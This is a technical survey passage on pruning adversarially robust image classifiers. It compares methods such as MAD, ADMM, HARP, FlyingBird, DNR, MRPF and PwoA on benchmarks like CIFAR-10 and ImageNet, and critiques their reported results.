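Lee, Kim and Ro (2022) returned to second-order saliency in *Masking Adversarial Damage* and applied it to the adversarial loss. They argue that the usual formula, which assumes the first-order term is zero, fails here because even an adversarially trained network misclassifies many adversarial examples. This is not quite right for the average loss, which can be high where its gradient is zero, but it does hold for individual examples, whose gradients may be nonzero even when they average to zero.

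Their method, MAD, first looks for a nearby network that handles the attacked images better:

1. Attack the adversarially trained network with PGD.
2. Multiply each weight by a mask entry between zero and one. Adjust the mask for 20 steps to minimise the loss on the attacked images, with the weights held fixed. Call the result $m^*$.
3. Use second derivatives to estimate how much the loss rises from the masked network back to the original one, and divide this rise among the weights.
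4. Average each weight's share over the training data, remove the weights with the smallest averages, and train the rest adversarially for 60 epochs.

The weights of the two networks differ by $d=w\odot(1-m^*)$, so the estimated rise is

$$\Delta L_{\text{MAD}}=\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H\,d$$

Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, this formula includes the interactions between weights, but the Hessian is far too large to compute. A single layer with 512 input channels, 512 filters and 3 × 3 windows has 2.36 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries.

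Lee and colleagues make the calculation practical in three steps. First, they replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of pairs of gradients and so requires only first derivatives. They then use the K-FAC approximation, which builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. The matrix $A$ describes which inputs to the layer tend to be active together, and $Z$ does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. For the layer described above, $A$ is 4,608 × 4,608 and $Z$ is 512 × 512, so together they have about 21.5 million entries. Finally, they keep only the diagonal of $Z$, which removes the interactions between filters but preserves those between weights in the same filter.

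The score of weight $j$ in filter $i$ is then

$$S_{ij}=\tfrac12\,Z_{ii}\;d_{ij}\,(A\,d_i)_j$$

where $d_i$ lists the differences for that filter's weights. A weight can get a high score if the mask reduced it a lot, if its input tends to be active together with those of other reduced weights, and if the loss depends strongly on the filter's output.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained VGG-16 with 81.3% clean accuracy and 45.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At 90% sparsity, the network pruned with MAD had 81.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 42.4% with magnitude pruning, 42.9% with ADMM and 43.5% with HYDRA. The differences were smaller on ResNet-18, where MAD reached 48.2% and magnitude pruning 47.8%. Piras and colleagues later tried to reproduce MAD's CIFAR-10 results but fell about five points short.

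Lee and colleagues also tested the score directly by reversing the order of removal. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for VGG-16:

| Weights removed | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the lowest scores | 81.4% / 45.1% | 61.5% / 35.0% |
| Random ones | 70.5% / 39.7% | 46.3% / 28.4% |
| Those with the highest scores | 69.6% / 38.7% | 53.2% / 30.1% |

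Removing the lowest-scoring weights clearly worked best, but removing the highest-scoring weights first did less harm than expected if the scores measure importance well. Compared with random pruning, it lowered robust accuracy by only one point at 90% sparsity and did better at 99%. Adversarial training of the remaining weights probably hid some of the damage.

Part of MAD's lead over random pruning may also be largely unrelated to attacks. Its score contains products of weights, so it favours large ones, and magnitude pruning alone recovered half of the 5.4-point difference at 90% sparsity. According to the survey by Piras and colleagues, MAD ranks weights across the whole network, whereas HYDRA prunes every layer by the same ratio. Some of MAD's advantage over HYDRA could therefore come from better layer ratios. Lee and colleagues did not test MAD's ranking with equal ratios, at least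 in their main comparisons.

### Alternating robust training and projection

Ye and colleagues published the earliest of these three methods in 2019. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for problems in which one part of the goal suits gradient descent and another part does not. Here, gradient descent can lower the robust loss but can't enforce a limit on the number of weights. ADMM therefore keeps two versions of the weights. The version $\theta$ may have as many nonzero weights as it likes, while $z$ must obey the limit, and a third list $u$ records how far apart they have been. The program repeats three steps:

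1. Train $\theta$ adversarially, with a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2$ added to the robust loss.
2. Project $\theta+u$ onto the sparsity limit, which means finding the closest list of weights that obeys it. To do this, keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each layer and set the others to zero. The result is the new $z$.
3. Add $\theta-z$ to $u$.

(Ye and colleagues multiply the addition in step 3 by $\rho$, but that factor belongs to a form of the method that scales $u$ differently.) After enough rounds, the two versions of the weights should nearly agree, so deleting the weights that are zero in $z$ does little damage. Training then continues with only the remaining weights.

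ADMM has no separate importance score. Its projection looks like magnitude pruning, but it adds $u$ to the weights before comparing their sizes. Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and may keep only one. The first projection keeps 0.5, and $u$ becomes 0.4 for the other weight. The penalty then pushes that weight down. If shrinking it would raise the robust loss a lot, training might reduce it only to 0.3. Adding $u$ gives 0.7, which is more than 0.5, so the next projection keeps this weight and drops the other. Unlike magnitude pruning after training, ADMM can change its choice when a smaller weight matters more to the robust loss.

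To remove whole filters, Ye and colleagues apply the same projection to each filter's squared norm. They pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in this way on CIFAR-10, with the same pruning ratio in every layer, and compared three ways to reach each size. The table gives clean and robust accuracy:

| Filters kept | Small network trained from scratch | Pruned after training, then retrained | ADMM |
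|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 80.79% / 46.4% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 1/4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.59% / 46.17% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 1/8 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 69.47% / 42.14% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 1/16 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 60.26% / 36.18% | 64.17% / 37.99% |

ADMM beats plain pruning and retraining by 0.7 to 1.8 points of robust accuracy. It beats training a small network from scratch by 3.6 points at the smallest size, but by only 0.4 at an eighth of the filters. This ResNet-18 result is a much weaker version of the earlier MNIST result, in which the small network failed completely. Ye and colleagues reported each network at the point where its average loss on the test images was lowest, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic and the smallest differences are in doubt.

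Sehwag and colleagues later compared HYDRA with ADMM on VGG-16, using the same dense network and adversarial training as Ye and colleagues. HYDRA's robust accuracy was 0.7 points higher at 90% sparsity and 3.8 points higher at 99%, where HYDRA reached 37.9% and ADMM 34.1%. HYDRA also took only 20 epochs to find the mask, compared with 100 for ADMM.

### Removing the most sensitive features

All of these methods retrain the network after pruning, so it is hard to tell how much the removed weights mattered. Suri and Evans (2020) tested the features in a network's last hidden layer more directly in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*. They had hoped that removing the most sensitive features would make the network more robust.

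They define a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change to its output that makes the network misclassify an image. In the last hidden layer this has a simple formula. Let $l_y$ be the score of the predicted class, $l_{\hat y}$ the score of another class, and $W_{i,y}$ and $W_{i,\hat y}$ the weights that connect feature $i$ to them. Adding $\delta$ to the feature closes the gap between the scores by $\delta\,(W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y})$, so the prediction changes at

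$$\Delta_i=\frac{l_y-l_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y}}$$

A small $\Delta_i$ means high sensitivity. If the gap is 6, a feature whose two weights differ by 2 has to change by 3 to close it, while one whose weights differ by 0.3 has to change by 20.

Suri and Evans attacked adversarially trained VGG-19 networks by altering images to change one chosen feature. These attacks generally succeeded more often when the feature was more sensitive by this measure. Trying the 16 most sensitive features in turn fooled one of the networks on 47.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, close to the 50.7% for ordinary PGD.

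Suri and Evans found no amount of pruning of sensitive features that improved robustness while preserving accuracy. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. The drop in robustness must come from an adversarially trained network, because PGD already fooled the ordinary one on nearly every image. Removing almost half of the features, chosen from the least sensitive, barely changed accuracy or robustness.

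The harmless removals are less informative than they look. Sensitivity was no longer related to attack success after about 400 of the 512 features, because the remaining features hardly varied across the dataset. A nearly constant feature can't help distinguish images, so any sensible criterion should be able to remove it. The test also covers only the last hidden layer, and its results may not apply to earlier ones.

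### Sensitive parts can carry an attack or resist it

The output depends strongly on a unit with high sensitivity, which can be a reason to remove the unit or to keep it. If an attacker's change reaches the output mainly through that unit, removing the unit could block the attack. But if the unit provides evidence for the correct class even when the image is under attack, removing it would make the network easier to fool.

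Researchers have used gradient magnitude both to decide what to remove and to decide what to restore. Piras and colleagues list RFP as pruning filters by "highest gradient magnitude", which by their naming means it removes the filters with the largest gradients. FlyingBird, another method in their survey, restores the weights with the largest gradients.

The sign of the first-order saliency can separate the two cases, at least for small changes. If $w_k\,\partial L/\partial w_k$ is positive on adversarial examples, weakening the connection lowers the robust loss, so the weight is a candidate for removal; if it is negative, weakening the connection raises the loss. HYDRA keeps the sign, so its search lowers the scores of weights that help the attack. The Taylor criterion loses the sign by taking the absolute value. MRS can't provide it either, because it measures how much harm a change to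 a layer could do, regardless of what the layer currently contributes.

MAD has the distinction partly backwards if removal is the only goal. Its mask reduces the weights whose reduction lowers the loss on attacked images, and these are the weights that can get high scores. A weight that the mask leaves at full strength on every image has $d_{ij}=0$ and a score of zero, so MAD would remove it first. Lee and colleagues keep the high-scoring weights because they expect adversarial training to make use of them. They may be right, since a weight that strongly affects the outcome of an attack is also one that training can usefully adjust. But the score then predicts which weights will be useful after retraining rather than which ones protect the network now.

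Pruning alone can make a network more robust if many of its weights help the attack. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to search for a robust mask that removes half the weights of a naturally trained VGG-16 with 95.0% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 43.5% without any change to the remaining weights. When they did the same with the adversarially trained VGG-16, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.9% to 51.4%. Adversarial training had apparently left few weights whose removal would make the network more robust, which is also consistent with Suri and Evans's finding that removing sensitive features did not improve robustness.

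## Learning how much to prune from each layer

HYDRA learns which weights to keep but prunes every layer by the same ratio. MRPF sets a ratio for each layer but uses a separate score to choose the channels. HARP, from *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), learns the ratios and the choice of weights together from the robust loss, using gradient descent to find the ratios. An earlier paper from the same group, *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, 2022), searched for layer ratios by reinforcement learning and showed that existing pruning methods could use them in place of equal ones.

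### Quotas, scores and a penalty for size

Let $a_l$ be the share of layer $l$'s weights that survive, so that the layer's pruning ratio is $1-a_l$. Gradient descent could push this share below zero or above one. HARP therefore adjusts an unrestricted number $r_l$, the layer's compression quota, and converts it into a share:

$$a_l=a_{\min}+(1-a_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_l}}$$

The minimum $a_{\min}$ is a tenth of $a_t$, the share of weights that the whole network should keep. For a target sparsity of 99%, $a_t$ is 1%, so every layer keeps at least 0.1% of its weights. A quota of 0 then keeps half of a layer's weights, and a quota of −2.2 keeps a tenth.

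Each weight also has a trainable score, which starts in proportion to the weight itself, as in HYDRA. The mask $m$ keeps the highest-scoring share $a_l$ of each layer. HARP leaves the weights $\theta$ alone and searches for the quotas $r$ and scores $S$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]+\gamma\,\max\left(\frac{N}{a_t\,p}-1,\ 0\right)$$

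Here $N$ is the number of weights the mask keeps and $p$ is the number in the dense network. The second term penalises a network that is larger than the target size. If the target is 1% and the network still has 10% of its weights, the penalty is 9 before multiplication by $\gamma$. At 2% it is 1, and at or below the target it is zero, so pruning past the target does not reduce the penalty further.

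The penalty is the same for a weight in any layer. Suppose that removing another 1,000 weights would raise the robust loss by 0.01 in layer A and by 0.03 in layer B. Restoring 1,000 weights in B and removing 1,000 from A would then lower the loss by 0.02 and leave the penalty unchanged. An ideal search would keep making such exchanges until the rise in loss per removed weight, which MRS doesn't measure, was the same in every layer that had not reached a limit.

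A small change to a layer's quota usually leaves the mask unchanged, so HARP uses the same kind of substitute gradient as HYDRA. This makes the actual search cruder, because the gradient combines the first-order saliencies of all the weights in the layer, even though raising the quota slightly would bring back only those just below the cut-off.

### The order of training

HARP works in stages. For CIFAR-10 and a target of 99% sparsity, they are:

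1. Adversarially train the dense network for 100 epochs, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every layer the same quota, so that each keeps 10% of its weights.
3. Attack the current sparse network, and update the quotas and scores together. Start with a small $\gamma$ and raise it in steps of 0.01 until the network reaches the target size.
4. Hold $\gamma$ at that value and continue the search, which can now concentrate on the robust loss. Steps 3 and 4 together take 20 epochs.
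5. Fix the mask and fine-tune the surviving weights with adversarial training for another 100 epochs.

In Zhao and Wressnegger's example, a VGG-16 reached its target when $\gamma$ was 0.11. With steps of 0.001, the network never reached the target, while steps of 1.0 limited its final performance. Smaller steps also left more weights in the first and last layers and fewer in the middle.

To prune channels, HARP scores each channel instead of each weight and replaces the weight count in the penalty with the network's FLOPs, so the user can set a target FLOPs reduction directly. In a ResNet, shortcut layers use the same pruning ratios as the layers they have to match.

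### The ratios it learns

Zhao and Wressnegger publish the ratios as charts. In a VGG-16 pruned to 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HARP mainly preserves the first six layers and the last one, and prunes more from the layers between them. It also preserves more at both ends of the network at 99.9% sparsity. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it keeps more of the early layers and the final classifying layer than two fixed rules, LAMP and ERK, do. ERK sets the ratios from the dimensions of the layers.

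The first six layers of VGG-16 hold only 8% of its convolutional weights, so pruning them lightly keeps few extra weights. Pruning them as heavily as the other layers can badly damage the network. At 99.9% sparsity, pruning every layer by the same ratio leaves about two of the first layer's 1,728 weights, so at most two of its 64 filters still respond to the image. BCS-P, a method that is supposed to pick connections from across the whole network, also left two weights in that layer. Its VGG-16 ended up with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

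MRPF's pruned ResNet-18 has nearly the opposite pattern, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because they concern different architectures and MRPF removes channels.

### Equal ratios against learned ones

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the two parts of HARP separately. One variant learns the scores but prunes every layer equally. The other learns the ratios but keeps the scores at their starting values, so it removes the smallest weights in each layer. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD as the attack:

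| Network and sparsity | Only scores learned | Only ratios learned | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 72.1% / 43.7% | 76.4% / 46.6% | 80.3% / 50.4% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 65.1% / 39.8% | 76.2% / 46.7% | 78.5% / 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 57.7% / 35.9% | 41.7% / 27.5% | 64.0% / 39.4% |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | 50.3% / 34.0% | 36.8% / 28.0% | 59.1% / 37.4% |

At 99% sparsity, learning the ratios as well as the scores added 6.7 points of robust accuracy on ResNet-18 and 8.9 on VGG-16. At 99.9%, it added about 3.4 on both. Some of this may come from the gradual rise in $\gamma$, which only the full method used. Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that ratios matter more at high sparsity and scores at extreme sparsity.

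The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. HYDRA is essentially the same as the variant that learns scores with equal ratios, and the two have similar results at 99% sparsity. At 99.9%, however, the same paper reports robust accuracy of only 26.3% for HYDRA on ResNet-18 and 20.6% on VGG-16, 10 and 13 points below the variant in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If HYDRA's figures are the right ones for learned scores with equal ratios, learning only the ratios works better at 99.9% too.

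Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 does not require learning the ratios. Zhao and Wressnegger also ran HYDRA with ratios from ERK and LAMP. The robust accuracies, again under PGD, were:

| Network, dataset and sparsity | HYDRA, equal ratios | HYDRA with ERK | HYDRA with LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 99% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 99.9% | 26.3% | 35.1% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
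| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 99% | 41.5% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 99.9% | 20.6% | 34.3% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90% | 23.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 99% | 12.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 14.7% |

On CIFAR-10, LAMP closed 73% to 94% of the gap between equal ratios and HARP. On ImageNet, both fixed rules made HYDRA worse, while HARP improved on it by two to four points. The ImageNet result is the paper's best evidence for learning the ratios, although it comes from one architecture. HARP also prunes gradually during its search, whereas HYDRA works at the final sparsity from the start, so the ratios may not account for the whole difference.

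Unequal ratios also help networks that have no robustness to preserve. When Zhao and Wressnegger pruned naturally trained networks to 99.9% sparsity, HYDRA kept much more clean accuracy with LAMP's ratios than with equal ones. Much of the gain at extreme sparsity therefore probably comes from avoiding bottlenecks, which would hurt any network.

The case for learned ratios is weaker for channel pruning. On CIFAR-10, HARP performed about as well as ADMM with a uniform ratio up to a 75% reduction in FLOPs, and better at 90% and 95%.

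### FlyingBird

Other methods start with a sparse network and change its connections while they train it. FlyingBird is one of these. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, designed it mainly to reduce robust overfitting, the tendency of adversarially trained networks to become less robust on new images late in training. Their dense ResNet-18 reached 51.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then fell to 43.6% by the end. FlyingBird works as follows:

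1. Set a pruning ratio for each layer with Ideal Gas Quotas (IGQ), a formula based on an analogy with physics, and remove weights at random to match.
2. Train the remaining weights adversarially for 2,000 batches.
3. Remove the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Restore the same number of missing weights, choosing those with the largest gradients. Start them at zero.
5. Return to step 2. The share of weights exchanged begins at 50% and shrinks as training goes on.

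A missing weight is zero, so its first-order saliency is also zero and can't be used to choose which weights to restore. The gradient can be used because it measures how quickly the loss would fall once the weight began to move. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on a weight lowers the loss by about 0.004 if its gradient is 0.2, but by only about 0.00001 if its gradient is 0.01. The gradients come from adversarial examples, so FlyingBird considers robustness when it restores weights, but it removes them based on size alone.

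FlyingBird+ also lets the total sparsity change. It removes slightly more weights if the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images has been growing, and restores slightly more if the validation loss has stopped improving. The ResNet-18 that started at 80% sparsity needed half as many FLOPs with FlyingBird+ as with plain FlyingBird.

FlyingBird probably keeps the layer ratios that IGQ sets, although the paper doesn't specify whether it ranks weights within each layer or across the whole network. Moving connections between layers would normally change the FLOPs, because a weight in an early layer takes part in more operations than one in a late layer. Yet Chen and colleagues report exactly the same inference FLOPs for FlyingBird as for the network that keeps its random IGQ mask throughout. The starting ratios also affected the final robust accuracy of FlyingBird+, which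 was 49.1% from equal ratios and between 50.6% and 51.3% from five unequal ones. They mattered less for HARP, where starting from equal, ERK or LAMP ratios changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Their results make it possible to separate the effect of the ratios from that of the rewiring. For the dense ResNet-18 and its sparse versions, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was:

| Method | Sparsity | FLOPs reduction | Robust accuracy |
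|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0% | 0% | 51.1% |
| Random mask, equal ratios | 80% | 80% | 49.3% |
| Random mask, IGQ ratios | 80% | 69% | 51.1% |
| FlyingBird | 80% | 69% | 51.6% |
| Random mask, equal ratios | 90% | 90% | 47.1% |
| Random mask, IGQ ratios | 90% | 82% | 49.7% |
| FlyingBird | 90% | 82% | 51.0% |

At equal sparsity, changing the ratios improved robust accuracy more than rewiring did, by 1.8 points against 0.5 at 80% sparsity and 2.7 against 1.2 at 90%. But the IGQ networks also need more arithmetic. The IGQ network with 90% sparsity and the equal-ratio network with 80% have similar FLOPs reductions, and their robust accuracy differs by only 0.4 points. Blalock and colleagues also found that the comparison between global and equal pruning on clean images depended on how size was measured. An engineer who needs a fast network can't assume that ratios that improve robustness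 at equal sparsity will also improve it at equal FLOPs.

### Dynamic Network Rewiring

Dynamic Network Rewiring (DNR), described in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020), moves connections between layers. The user sets only the sparsity of the whole network, and a single training run determines each layer's pruning ratio, with no fine-tuning afterward.

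DNR decides where to add connections from their momentum, a running average of each weight's recent gradients. Once per epoch, it does the following:

1. Remove a fixed share of the surviving weights from every layer, smallest first.
2. Measure the momentum of each layer's surviving weights, and divide it by the total for all the layers.
3. Restore as many weights as were removed, dividing them among the layers in proportion to these results.
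4. Within each layer, restore the missing weights with the largest momentum.

Suppose two layers have 100 surviving weights each and account for 70% and 30% of the momentum. If DNR removes half of the weights, each layer loses 50. The first then gets back 70 and the second 30, leaving them with 120 and 80. If the momentum split stayed the same, repeated rounds would bring them towards 140 and 60, the same proportions as the momentum. In practice the split keeps changing, and the share of weights that DNR removes falls from 50% towards zero, which lets the ratios settle.

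The loss gives equal weight to clean and adversarial images. It also penalizes moving the surviving weights away from their values at the start of the epoch. Kundu and colleagues found that this penalty raised robust accuracy by two to three points, so DNR's results depend on more than how much it prunes from each layer.

Poorly chosen pruning ratios can reduce robust accuracy. Kundu and colleagues pruned VGG-16 using ADMM with nearly equal ratios in all layers except the first, and the network reached 32.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 94.9% sparsity. With tuned ratios, ADMM reached 40.6% at 94.0% sparsity. DNR reached 43.2% at 95.2% without any tuning by hand. Kundu and colleagues measured these accuracies with a seven-step PGD attack and did not use AutoAttack.

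Kundu and colleagues also measured layer sensitivity directly, by removing 95% of one layer of VGG-16 at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. A similar test at several pruning ratios would be a natural check on MRS. Pruning some layers affected clean and adversarial accuracy quite differently, which supports measuring robustness separately. They plotted the sensitivities beside DNR's ratios but did not use them to prune a network.

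### Learned ratios or sensitivity scores?

For ResNet-18, computing MRS sensitivity scores can take only a little less computation than HARP's search. MRS needs about ten forward and backward passes for each layer, or 170 for the 17 main convolutional layers. HARP's 20 epochs need about 220, because each update takes ten passes for the attack and one for the quotas and scores. The computation for MRS also grows with the number of layers, whereas HARP adjusts all the layers in the same pass. HARP's search also selects the individual weights to prune.

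MRS has the advantage when an engineer wants several networks of different sizes, because one set of scores works for every target. For each target, HARP has to repeat its search, and DNR and FlyingBird have to train a new network from the start. However, DNR and FlyingBird do not need a dense network first. DNR takes 200 epochs in total, while HARP takes 220, including initial training and fine-tuning. When Zhao and Wressnegger compared DNR and HARP on CIFAR-10 at about 95% sparsity, HARP was roughly two points more robust and DNR was slightly more accurate on clean images.

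Learning the ratios also accounts better for how layers affect each other. MRS changes one layer while leaving the others intact, whereas HARP runs its attacks on a network with every layer already pruned. If heavy pruning of one layer makes the next more important, the next layer can keep more weights. HARP freezes the weights during the search, so it can't account for how fine-tuning will change them. DNR and FlyingBird train the weights and the mask together, so they can adjust to some of these changes. But learning doesn't guarantee good ratios, as BCS-P's collapse shows. Starting BCS-P from LAMP's ratios prevented the collapse and raised its robust accuracy on VGG-16 from 10% to 30%.

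Learned ratios are harder to explain than MRS values, which at least have a definition. Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theory of why HARP arrives at particular ratios, and hope that a future formula could replace the search. The ratios also shouldn't be read as a measure of each layer's importance, because quite different ways of dividing the weights can work almost equally well. LAMP kept more of VGG-16's middle layers and HARP more of its ends, yet at 99.9% sparsity their robust accuracies differed by only 1.4 points.

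No study appears to compare learned ratios with robustness sensitivity scores on the same dense network, at the same size and with the same fine-tuning. Zhao and Wressnegger come closest, but they compare learned ratios with LAMP and ERK, which do not measure robustness. A test of MRS against LAMP could also include HARP's ratios, using the same score to choose the weights within each layer. The test would have to match both sparsity and FLOPs, since FlyingBird's results suggest that matching only one can change the size of the advantage.

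## What fine-tuning contributes

Most of these methods train the surviving weights on adversarial examples, so a pruned network's robustness may come more from that training than from the choice of which weights to keep. Bai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning largely determines how robust a pruned network becomes, and that the criterion for choosing channels makes little difference. They base this on experiments that change one part of MRPF at a time.

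### How MRPF fine-tunes

MRPF first trains the dense network for 500 epochs, apparently on clean images only. After pruning, it trains the smaller network for 90 epochs, with a learning rate that falls from 0.02 to 0.0001 on the CIFAR datasets. Bai and colleagues use two recipes for this stage. The simple one mixes a small share of adversarial examples, usually 20%, into the clean training images. The full one uses the TRADES loss, which balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack, and finds its adversarial examples with ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

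Including a small share of adversarial examples in fine-tuning has a large effect on robustness. In a ResNet-56 with 64% fewer FLOPs, raising the share from zero to 20% increased accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 44.3% to 66.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Raising it to 50% increased PGD accuracy by one more point. At 100%, clean accuracy fell to 23.0%, but accuracy under PGD was 46.5%. Accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave any image unchanged. The network had probably learned to recognise traces of the attack it trained on.

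### Changing the criterion and changing the training

For the main ablations, Bai and colleagues used the full recipe and AutoAttack at 8/255. MRPF normally combines magnitude with TRADES. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Criterion | Fine-tuning | FLOPs reduction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | TRADES | 52.56% | 83.58% | 48.78% |
| Taylor | TRADES | 52.56% | 83.23% | 48.76% |
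| LAMP | TRADES | 52.56% | 85.17% | 47.96% |
| Magnitude | TRADES | 74.47% | 83.23% | 51.95% |
| Magnitude | MART | 74.47% | 83.35% | 40.47% |
| Magnitude | PGD | 74.47% | 85.76% | 30.45% |

PGD in the last row means ordinary adversarial training. MART is a variant that puts extra weight on images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Changing the criterion moved robust accuracy by less than one point, while changing the training moved it by more than 21. On VGG-16 the differences were 2.2 and 14.1 points. TRADES gave the highest robust accuracy in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. The exception was MobileViT on SVHN, where PGD training reached 40.9% and TRADES 36.4%.

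The comparison of criteria only tests which channels to remove, because MRS has already fixed how many each layer loses. Within a layer, LAMP ranks larger weights higher, just as magnitude does. If the program applies LAMP to the norms of whole channels, it removes the same channels as magnitude pruning, and any difference between the two results is random variation in training. The criteria can select different channels only if the program scores single weights and adds up the scores for each channel.

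Random variation could easily account for the differences between criteria on ResNet-18. For what appears to be the same pruned network with TRADES at 74.47%, Bai and colleagues report 51.95% robust accuracy in one table and 50.86% in another. That gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst criteria.

The comparison of training methods shows that the training loss affects robustness, but not that it matters more after pruning than before it. Fine-tuning the dense network with TRADES, MART and PGD for the same 90 epochs might produce the same gaps. The two comparisons also use different compression levels, and the pruning criterion may matter more when fewer channels remain. With the simple recipe on CIFAR-100, magnitude and Taylor differed by 0.1 points under PGD attack at a 69% FLOPs reduction, but Taylor was 2.6 points better at 83%.

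The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the pruning criterion. Bai and colleagues removed 75% of the FLOPs from a ResNet-34 for Tiny-ImageNet, apparently without adversarial fine-tuning. With a step schedule, accuracy under PGD was 13.3% for magnitude pruning and 10.8% for random pruning. With a cosine schedule, it was 9.6% and 8.9%. Part of the step schedule's advantage existed before pruning, since the dense networks scored 11.9% with the step schedule and 10.8% with the cosine schedule.

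### Adversarial fine-tuning with and without MRS

Finding that the criterion matters little doesn't settle whether MRS sets useful pruning ratios. Bai and colleagues tested this by applying the simple recipe to networks pruned by magnitude, with and without MRS. On CIFAR-10 they obtained:

| Network | FLOPs reduction, without and with MRS | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
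| ResNet-18 | 51.60%, 55.63% | 10.78% → 21.06% | 66.79% → 67.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.05%, 90.73% | 13.91% → 15.80% | 62.67% → 62.79% |
| VGG-16 | 51.28%, 54.78% | 20.28% → 21.32% | 64.04% → 64.48% |
| VGG-16 | 64.14%, 68.67% | 18.86% → 19.43% | 62.66% → 63.13% |

In the first row, MRS nearly doubles robust accuracy, while in the others it adds 0.6 to 1.9 points. The first row probably contains a mistake, because the paper gives the same figure of 10.78% for this network after fine-tuning on clean images alone. If that figure were correct, adversarial fine-tuning would have raised accuracy under FGSM by 18 points but left accuracy under PGD unchanged to the second decimal place. It would also have left the lightly pruned ResNet-18 less robust than the heavily pruned one. A copying error would explain all of this, and the gain of only 0.4 points under FGSM is consistent with a small benefit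 from MRS.

The other three rows still favour MRS slightly, since two of those networks gained robustness despite losing more FLOPs. On MobileViT-xs, differences in FLOPs make the results harder to interpret. With MRS, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 3.9 to 5.4 points higher, but the networks also kept 10% to 22% more of their FLOPs. On CIFAR-100, the networks with MRS were 1.3 and 2.9 points more robust when larger than their counterparts, and 0.2 and 0.3 points less robust when smaller.

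Tiny-ImageNet provides the best evidence for MRS. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under PGD, apparently at 2/255:

| Criterion | FLOPs reduction, without and with MRS | Clean fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning with MRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 74.83%, 72.62% | 7.46% | 21.30% | 25.26% |
| Magnitude | 74.83%, 72.62% | 8.11% | 21.25% | 23.94% |
| Taylor | 84.03%, 88.77% | 8.67% | 19.32% | 20.82% |
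| Magnitude | 84.03%, 88.77% | 6.01% | 19.78% | 20.47% |

Adversarial fine-tuning added 11 to 14 points, and MRS added another 0.7 to 4.0. In the last two rows, the networks with MRS used about 30% less arithmetic than those without it and were still slightly more robust. At the heavier compression, adversarial fine-tuning also reduced the gap between the two criteria from 2.7 points to 0.5.

All of these comparisons use the simple recipe and a PGD attack whose steps may be too small. The AutoAttack results use TRADES, but every pruned network among them has MRS ratios. Separating the contribution of MRS from that of fine-tuning would require pruning the same dense network by the same ratio in every layer to the same size and FLOPs, then fine-tuning it with TRADES and testing it with AutoAttack. The revised paper doesn't include this control in its main text or appendix, so readers can't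 tell how much of MRPF's 48.78% comes from MRS.

### PwoA: keeping robustness without new attacks

MRPF gives a network most of its robustness after pruning. PwoA, short for "pruning without adversarial examples", starts with a robust network and tries to preserve that robustness. *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method for engineers who download such a network and lack the resources to attack it during fine-tuning.

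PwoA uses distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the robust dense network and the student is its pruned version. For each clean image, the student minimises

$$L_D=\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,T^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

where $T^\tau$ and $h^\tau$ are the probabilities of the teacher and the student. Both networks divide their class scores by the temperature $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature thus gives more weight to how the teacher ranks the wrong classes.

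A second term discourages each layer from passing on details of the image that don't help identify its class:

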